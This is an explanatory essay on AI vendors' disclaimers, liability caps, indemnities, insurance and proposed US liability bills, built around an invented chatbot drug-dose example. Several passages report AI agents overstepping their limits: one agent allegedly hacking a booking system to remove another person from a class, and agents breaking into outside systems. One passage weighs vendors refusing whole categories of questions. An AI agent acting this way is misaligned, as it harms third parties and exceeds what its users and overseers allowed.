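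Vendors are in the best position to find out which notices work, because they could show different ones to randomly chosen users and record who opens a source or asks a follow-up question. If a vendor has run such a test, an injured user's lawyers will want the results, which could show that a more specific warning would have worked or that the vendor knew its own notice didn't work.

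## Do disclaimers weaken the incentive to make AI reliable and safe?

A vendor that tests its disclaimer and finds that users ignore it could instead protect them by making the chatbot more accurate. But testing and extra safeguards cost money, and critics of disclaimers argue that vendors will spend too little on both if someone else pays for the errors.

If a vendor spends on reliability only while each extra dollar saves it at least a dollar in damages, fines or lost sales, then disclaimers and liability caps weaken its incentive to make AI reliable. They move some losses to customers, and the vendor saves nothing by preventing those losses. It therefore stops spending on reliability when another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of harm.

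How much loss a disclaimer shifts away from the vendor depends on the claim. An American court would probably enforce the cap against the clinic that wrote off its stock, but probably not against an injured user's strict liability claim. The new EU rules void such terms in injury claims. Even unenforceable terms can save the vendor money if they discourage people from suing.

### What a dose check is worth to the vendor

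Suppose a vendor has 10,000 subscribers who each ask 100 questions a year about drug doses, or a million questions in total. As in the earlier example, the chatbot gets 20 in 1,000 wrong, and a check against a pharmaceutical reference would reduce that to 2. Most wrong answers do no harm, because users notice them or the error is small, but one in 1,000 puts the user in hospital, at a cost of $50,000.

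In this invented example, 20 users a year end up in hospital without the check, at a total cost of $1 million. With the check, two do, at a cost of $100,000. If the check costs $400,000 a year, it prevents $900,000 of harm and is well worth having. The example shows when a vendor that cares only about money would install it.

| Rule | Without the check | With the check | Does the vendor install it? |
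|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Pays $1,000,000 in damages | Pays $400,000 for the check and $100,000 in damages | Yes |
| $100 cap per injury | Pays $2,000 in damages | Pays $400,000 for the check and $200 in damages | No |
| No liability, well-informed buyers | Pays nothing | Pays $400,000 but can charge up to $900,000 more | Yes |
| No liability, buyers who see a tenth of the risk | Pays nothing | Pays $400,000 but can charge at most $90,000 more | No |

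When the vendor has no liability, each subscriber loses an average of $100 a year without the check and $10 with it. A well-informed buyer would pay up to $90 extra for the safer version, and the check costs only $40 per subscriber. Buyers who underestimate the risk tenfold expect to lose $10 without the check and $1 with it, so they would pay at most $9. The row for the $100 cap assumes that buyers ignore the risk. Buyers who understood it would pay for the check under a cap too.

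This market can fail even when buyers know how often chatbots get doses wrong on average. If buyers can't tell which vendors check doses, no vendor can charge more for checking. Accuracy disclaimers don't help buyers distinguish between vendors, because nearly every vendor posts the same one.

The table assumes strict liability, but negligence law could also lead the vendor to install the check. A court that compared $400,000 with $900,000 would call it careless to leave the check out, and the vendor would have to pay. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. He expects negligence law to encourage better testing anyway, as it has in computer security. But claimants would have to show what a careful vendor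 does, and the industry has few settled norms.

Vendors also rarely pay for all the harm they cause. Some injured people never connect the injury to the chatbot, and others cannot afford a lawyer or cannot prove their case. If damages covered less than about 44% of the harm, the check would save the vendor less than the $400,000 it costs. Even a vendor with no disclaimer might then skip the check, so abolishing disclaimers alone would not fix the incentive.

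### The case that liability adds little

The strongest support for the view that disclaimers do little damage comes from an article about product liability in general. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) asks whether letting customers sue manufacturers is worth the cost. A fully effective disclaimer would have the same effect as abolishing these lawsuits, so if the lawsuits achieve little, the disclaimer does little harm.

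Polinsky and Shavell, who teach law and economics, accept that liability can make products safer. But they count only the safety it adds beyond what the market and regulators would have achieved without it. Customers stop buying products that hurt people, and Polinsky and Shavell give examples of widely sold products whose sales fell after reports of injuries. Many products, such as drugs and cars, must also meet safety regulations. Researchers had studied several widely sold products, and liability had not measurably improved the safety of any of them.

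For every dollar that a victim receives from a product liability lawsuit, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs, and manufacturers raise prices to cover their share. Health insurance often pays some of the victim's losses even without a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak where market forces and regulation are strong, even assuming that juries make no systematic errors. They say that the same method works for services, so it doesn't matter here whether a chatbot is a product.

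In the dose example, the vendor still pays $100,000 a year to two injured users after installing the check, so the legal costs come to over $100,000 a year. If the vendor installed the check only because of the threat of lawsuits, those legal costs are worth bearing, because the check is worth $500,000 a year more than it costs. If the vendor would have installed it anyway to protect its reputation, the legal costs have not made the product any safer.

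Chatbots only partly meet Polinsky and Shavell's conditions. They are widely sold, journalists write about their failures, and vendors compete on accuracy. The leading models have become far more accurate since 2023, even though their vendors disclaimed accuracy throughout. But competition rewards improvements that customers can see. Rare, dangerous errors occur in private conversations, and earlier experiments showed that people who get no feedback may follow a chatbot that is always wrong. A company can advertise a better average score without having fixed its chatbot's errors about drug doses.

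Regulation is weaker still. No American regulator checks a general-purpose chatbot's medical answers before release the way the Food and Drug Administration checks evidence about a new drug. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that binding federal safeguards stalled that month when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Axios reports that the EU has begun enforcing its AI Act and can currently impose fines over matters such as undisclosed AI interactions and unlabeled content. Stricter rules for high-risk systems are still to come.

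### Accountability as well as deterrence

*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) is a reply to Polinsky and Shavell in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Goldberg and Zipursky call the evidence "surprisingly scant" and consider it far too weak to justify abolishing a whole body of law. They add that few laws could be kept if social science studies had to prove that they work. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much.

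They point out that Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning applies to customers' negligence and warranty claims as well as to strict liability, which makes the proposal more radical than it looks. If a legislature adopted it, injured customers would have fewer claims than they had in the 19th century.

Their other objection is about fairness. They argue that someone wrongfully injured by a defective product should be able to hold its manufacturer accountable. On this view, the user with the $50,000 hospital bill has a good claim even if his lawsuit makes no future chatbot safer. Polinsky and Shavell say they left fairness out of their analysis, so better safety data would not settle the whole disagreement.

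Goldberg and Zipursky concede that product liability law is expensive, somewhat unpredictable and sometimes wrong about science. Their point about missing evidence also limits what critics of disclaimers can claim, because nobody has shown whether liability makes chatbots safer.

### Why buyers won't pay to protect strangers

Even Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who are not its customers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. These people cannot punish the company by buying less from it.

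The relative in the tenfold-dose case is in a similar position. Suppose that 12 of the 20 people hospitalized each year are relatives of users, and that users consider only their own injuries. A subscriber's own average loss is $40 a year without the check and $4 with it. Even a perfectly informed subscriber would pay only $36 for a check that costs $40, so the vendor leaves it out, although it would prevent as much harm as before. Most users care about their relatives and would probably pay somewhat more, but they have less reason to pay to protect the reputation of a pharmacist they have never met.

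With AI agents, the customer may even gain from harm to someone else. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. He got what he wanted, and other customers might prefer an agent that does the same.

Bargaining between vendor and customer therefore cannot justify leaving strangers without a remedy. But a disclaimer doesn't take away strangers' claims, so the vendor's incentive to protect strangers depends mainly on whether they can prove those claims. Proving them is hard for reasons unrelated to disclaimers.

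Indemnity clauses are a greater threat to that incentive. Anthropic can ask a consumer to reimburse it for the relative's claim, but few individuals could pay $50,000, while a business often could. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, says that frontier developers use business contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can barely test or fix the underlying model.

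Some of that transfer may be sensible. A clinic that builds a dosing app can connect the app to its own drug database more cheaply than the vendor could do so for every clinic. But the clinic cannot retrain the model, so an indemnity that covers every kind of error makes the clinic pay for some errors that only the vendor can prevent.

### Warnings and refusals

Users can sometimes prevent an accident at lower cost than the vendor can. Suppose a specific notice beside each dose led users to catch 60% of the dangerous errors, reducing the annual harm from $1 million to $400,000. Adding the dose check would then prevent only another $360,000 of harm, which is less than the check costs.

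Checking 600,000 answers at a minute each also costs users $150,000 if their time is worth $15 an hour. With the remaining $400,000 of harm, relying on the notice costs $550,000, while the dose check alone costs $500,000, including the two injuries it misses. The notice would be the better choice if users could check faster or the vendor's check cost more. However, a notice saves nothing if users ignore it, and most experiments suggest that they largely ignore "can make mistakes."

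Heavy liability can also lead a vendor to withdraw a useful product. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts find new products harder to assess than familiar ones, and that a legal bias against new kinds of risk would discourage companies from developing new products, even ones that were safer overall.

For a chatbot, withdrawal can mean refusing a whole category of questions. Suppose most people use a free version, so the vendor earns only $300,000 a year from dose questions, though the answers are worth $1 million to users. Under full liability, answering them costs the vendor $500,000 even with the check, so it would do better to refuse, and users would lose answers worth twice what they cost. With a $100 cap, the vendor would answer without the check, and the $1 million of harm would equal the full value of the answers.

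So in this example, full liability leads to too few answers, and the cap leads to answers that are too dangerous. A negligence rule comes closer to the right balance. If the vendor installs the check, it owes no damages for the remaining two injuries, but it still needs another $100,000 to cover the check's cost, which a small fee for medical questions might raise.

### Where vendors accept liability

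According to the incentive argument, vendors will avoid responsibility for their outputs whenever they can, but some have accepted it for copyright claims. Microsoft promised in September 2023 to defend its commercial Copilot customers against such claims, and Google and OpenAI made similar promises that autumn. Under their contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic now cover these claims without a cap.

These indemnities support the view that business customers can bargain over risk. The protection also depends on precautions, since a customer who switches off OpenAI's safety or citation features can lose it. The vendor pays for losses arising from its training data, and the customer pays for those arising from its own misuse.

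But vendors have not extended the same promise to wrong answers. One explanation is that the vendor controls much of the infringement risk, while the loss from a factual error depends on what the customer does with the answer, such as using an inexpensive one to place a $40,000 drug order. A less flattering explanation is that copyright owners are wealthy and aren't party to the contract, so they will sue the vendor whatever its terms say, and promising to protect customers costs it relatively little extra. The indemnities and contracts don't show whether accepting the risk made vendors copy less, and no study has isolated that effect.

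Some vendors guarantee the accuracy of narrower products. Intuit promises to pay tax penalties and interest caused by a calculation error in its TurboTax software. Calculations have one right answer, so Intuit can test them in advance and tell afterwards whether its software was at fault. The reinsurer Munich Re has for years insured performance guarantees that AI companies give their customers. A vendor could offer a similar guarantee for a dosing app with an agreed test, but a guarantee covering every answer from a general-purpose chatbot would be very hard to price.

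### What insurance changes

Insurance could restore some of the incentive that a disclaimer removes. An insurer that has to pay for dose errors would charge more for a chatbot without a check for them. If the check reduced expected claims by $900,000 a year, lowering premiums by even part of that amount could make the check worthwhile.

Insurers can do this only if they cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. A clinic whose insurer adopts one may find that neither the insurer nor the AI vendor will pay for a patient's injury. Its best protection is then to use AI less or demand better terms, but a small clinic has little bargaining power.

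The exclusions also weaken the argument that customers can insure against whatever vendors disclaim. But they are optional, and their existence doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Meanwhile, in 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering policies, developed by the start-up Armilla, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers that sell such policies have a reason to measure the tool's performance before they set a price.

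Insurance can also weaken incentives. A vendor with full cover and a flat premium pays no more if it leaves out the dose check. Insurers usually respond with deductibles, limits and tests, so the effect depends on the policy.

### Changes after lawsuits

Disclaimers did not remove every reason for OpenAI and Character.AI to change their products. Both companies had terms that limited their liability. OpenAI still introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's parents sued it, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about a year after Megan Garcia's lawsuit.

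The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes, because both companies also faced bad publicity, regulators' questions and proposed laws. The new measures dealt with children and self-harm, where a disclaimer is a weak defense, and they provide little evidence about ordinary factual errors in answers to adults.

**No study isolates the effect of disclaimers on how reliable or safe vendors make AI.** Researchers would need to compare vendors that can rely on disclaimers with similar vendors that can't, but most vendors use nearly the same terms. The EU's rules may not provide a clean comparison either. A vendor that adds a dose check to protect itself in Munich will probably give it to users in Toronto too, because maintaining two versions costs money. Accuracy would then rise in both places, and comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the law had no effect.

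### Jurors who blame the AI system

Even where a disclaimer has no legal effect, the vendor's incentive depends on how much fault a jury assigns to the vendor. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI system itself, which the law does not allow because the system is not a legal person.

In an online study, 199 Americans each received two of four stories about accidental harm. The stories involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system could not bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

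Among the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 36% initially blamed the AI system in at least one story. They blamed it much more often in the stories about the manuscript and the lost data, in which the company had helped cause the harm. One participant gave the AI system 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

Three participants who read about the leaked manuscript started with exactly the same division and then reassigned the AI system's 15% in different ways:

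| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company absorbs the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Blame moves to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

How often blame shifted to victims and users depends on who should have taken on the AI system's share of it. If the company should have absorbed the whole share, as an employer does for an employee, blame shifted to the victim or user in 71 of 97 cases (73%). If everyone's share should have grown in proportion, blame shifted in 26 of 95 cases (27%). The lower figure is the more cautious estimate because it leaves out people who only scaled up their original answers.

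These differences could determine whether a vendor installs the dose check. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, a vendor that bears 55% of the fault in every case would save $495,000 a year in damages by installing the check, more than its $400,000 cost. A vendor that bears 30% would save only $270,000.

An instruction to check outputs would give jurors another reason to blame the user, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test disclaimers, so their experiment cannot show how strong that effect would be. Participants also decided from short summaries, without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating with other jurors. The first form listed the AI system as a possible culprit, which may have prompted some participants to blame it.

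The researchers suggest joint and several liability for companies and users that handle generative AI carelessly. The victim could then collect the full compensation from any one of them, so shifting blame from the company to a penniless user would no longer reduce what the victim received. But blame shifted to the victim would still reduce the award. Joint and several liability could also make a company with 1% of the fault pay nearly all the compensation, which might encourage the unnecessary refusals that critics of liability fear.

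The experiment is some evidence that jurors would not distort their findings to get around such a rule. Participants rarely moved someone's share of the fault across a legal threshold when they learned how that would affect the compensation.

### The AI LEAD Act would void some waivers

Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would restrict disclaimers directly. Section 201 would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights, restrict where or how someone can bring a claim, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The rule would cover contracts with consumers and contracts between developers and deployers.

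A $100 liability cap would be hard to defend under that wording when the loss is a hospital bill, and the ban on restricting procedures might also cover arbitration clauses and class action waivers. It is less clear that the clinic's $6,000 cap would fail, because a court might consider a year's fees a reasonable limit between businesses. Accuracy disclaimers would still count as warnings.

The bill would move the vendor in the dose example closer to full liability. But an injured user who alleged a bad design would still have to prove carelessness, so the vendor could avoid paying by installing the check. The bill would also let claimants sue a deployer instead if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. That would give deployers a reason to choose vendors that could pay a judgment.

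The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that Congress would be basing a federal system on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. Supporters can answer that waiting for verdicts leaves vendors' incentives unchanged for years, especially when companies settle. A tracker page, wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025.

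### The RISE Act would reward disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act takes nearly the opposite approach. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would protect developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI for a client. In return, a developer would have to publish:

- a model card describing training data sources, test results, limitations and safeguards
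- the instructions that shape the model's behavior, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety
- clear documentation for professionals of known limitations, ways the model fails and appropriate uses

The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the AI fails. If it missed that deadline and the omission caused harm, it would lose the protection. The protection also would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

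This requires much more than a disclaimer that the model "can make mistakes". A vendor that knew its model misplaced decimal points in drug doses would have to say so. The bill is meant to turn the misinformed buyers in the dose example into well-informed ones. A doctor who remains liable for malpractice has good reason to pay for the version with the dose check, so liability still encourages safety indirectly.

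Patients lose their claim against the developer even though they don't read the model card or choose the chatbot. They have to rely on the doctor to notice the limitation and act on it. A developer could also disclose a 2% error rate accurately, leave it unfixed and keep its protection. Since the duty covers only known limitations, some developers might prefer not to look too hard for them, although deliberate ignorance could amount to recklessness.

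The bill would not affect the user in the tenfold-dose case, who consulted the chatbot without a professional. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that the bill creates no "blanket immunity" and that professionals would still have to verify outputs. The bill has had no cosponsors and no action since its introduction on June 12, 2025, according to AIP's tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*.

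### The senators' liability push

After AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, senators took up liability again at a hearing on September 30, 2026. Hawley argued that AI agents are products and that their makers should pay if reckless design causes serious harm. Several senators from both parties said liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

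The bill Hawley promoted would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). It would also clarify that criminal hacking laws apply to them. Roll Call described the bill on October 1 as still to come, but Graham wrote the same day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it.

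Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so this bill would do little in the dose example, where a vendor that carelessly left out the check might not be reckless. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. But other Republicans on the panel mostly emphasized competition with China.

The attacks harmed organizations that had never accepted a vendor's terms, so voiding disclaimers would not have helped them. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is aimed at such victims and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

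Other proposals would further restrict the use of contracts to shift liability. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void business contracts that transfer a frontier developer's liability to others, and the Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress consider limits on developers' use of indemnities. These proposals would help a clinic that must compensate a patient but cannot recover the money from its vendor.

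Congress has enacted none of these bills, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new legislation that includes company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill they pass will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
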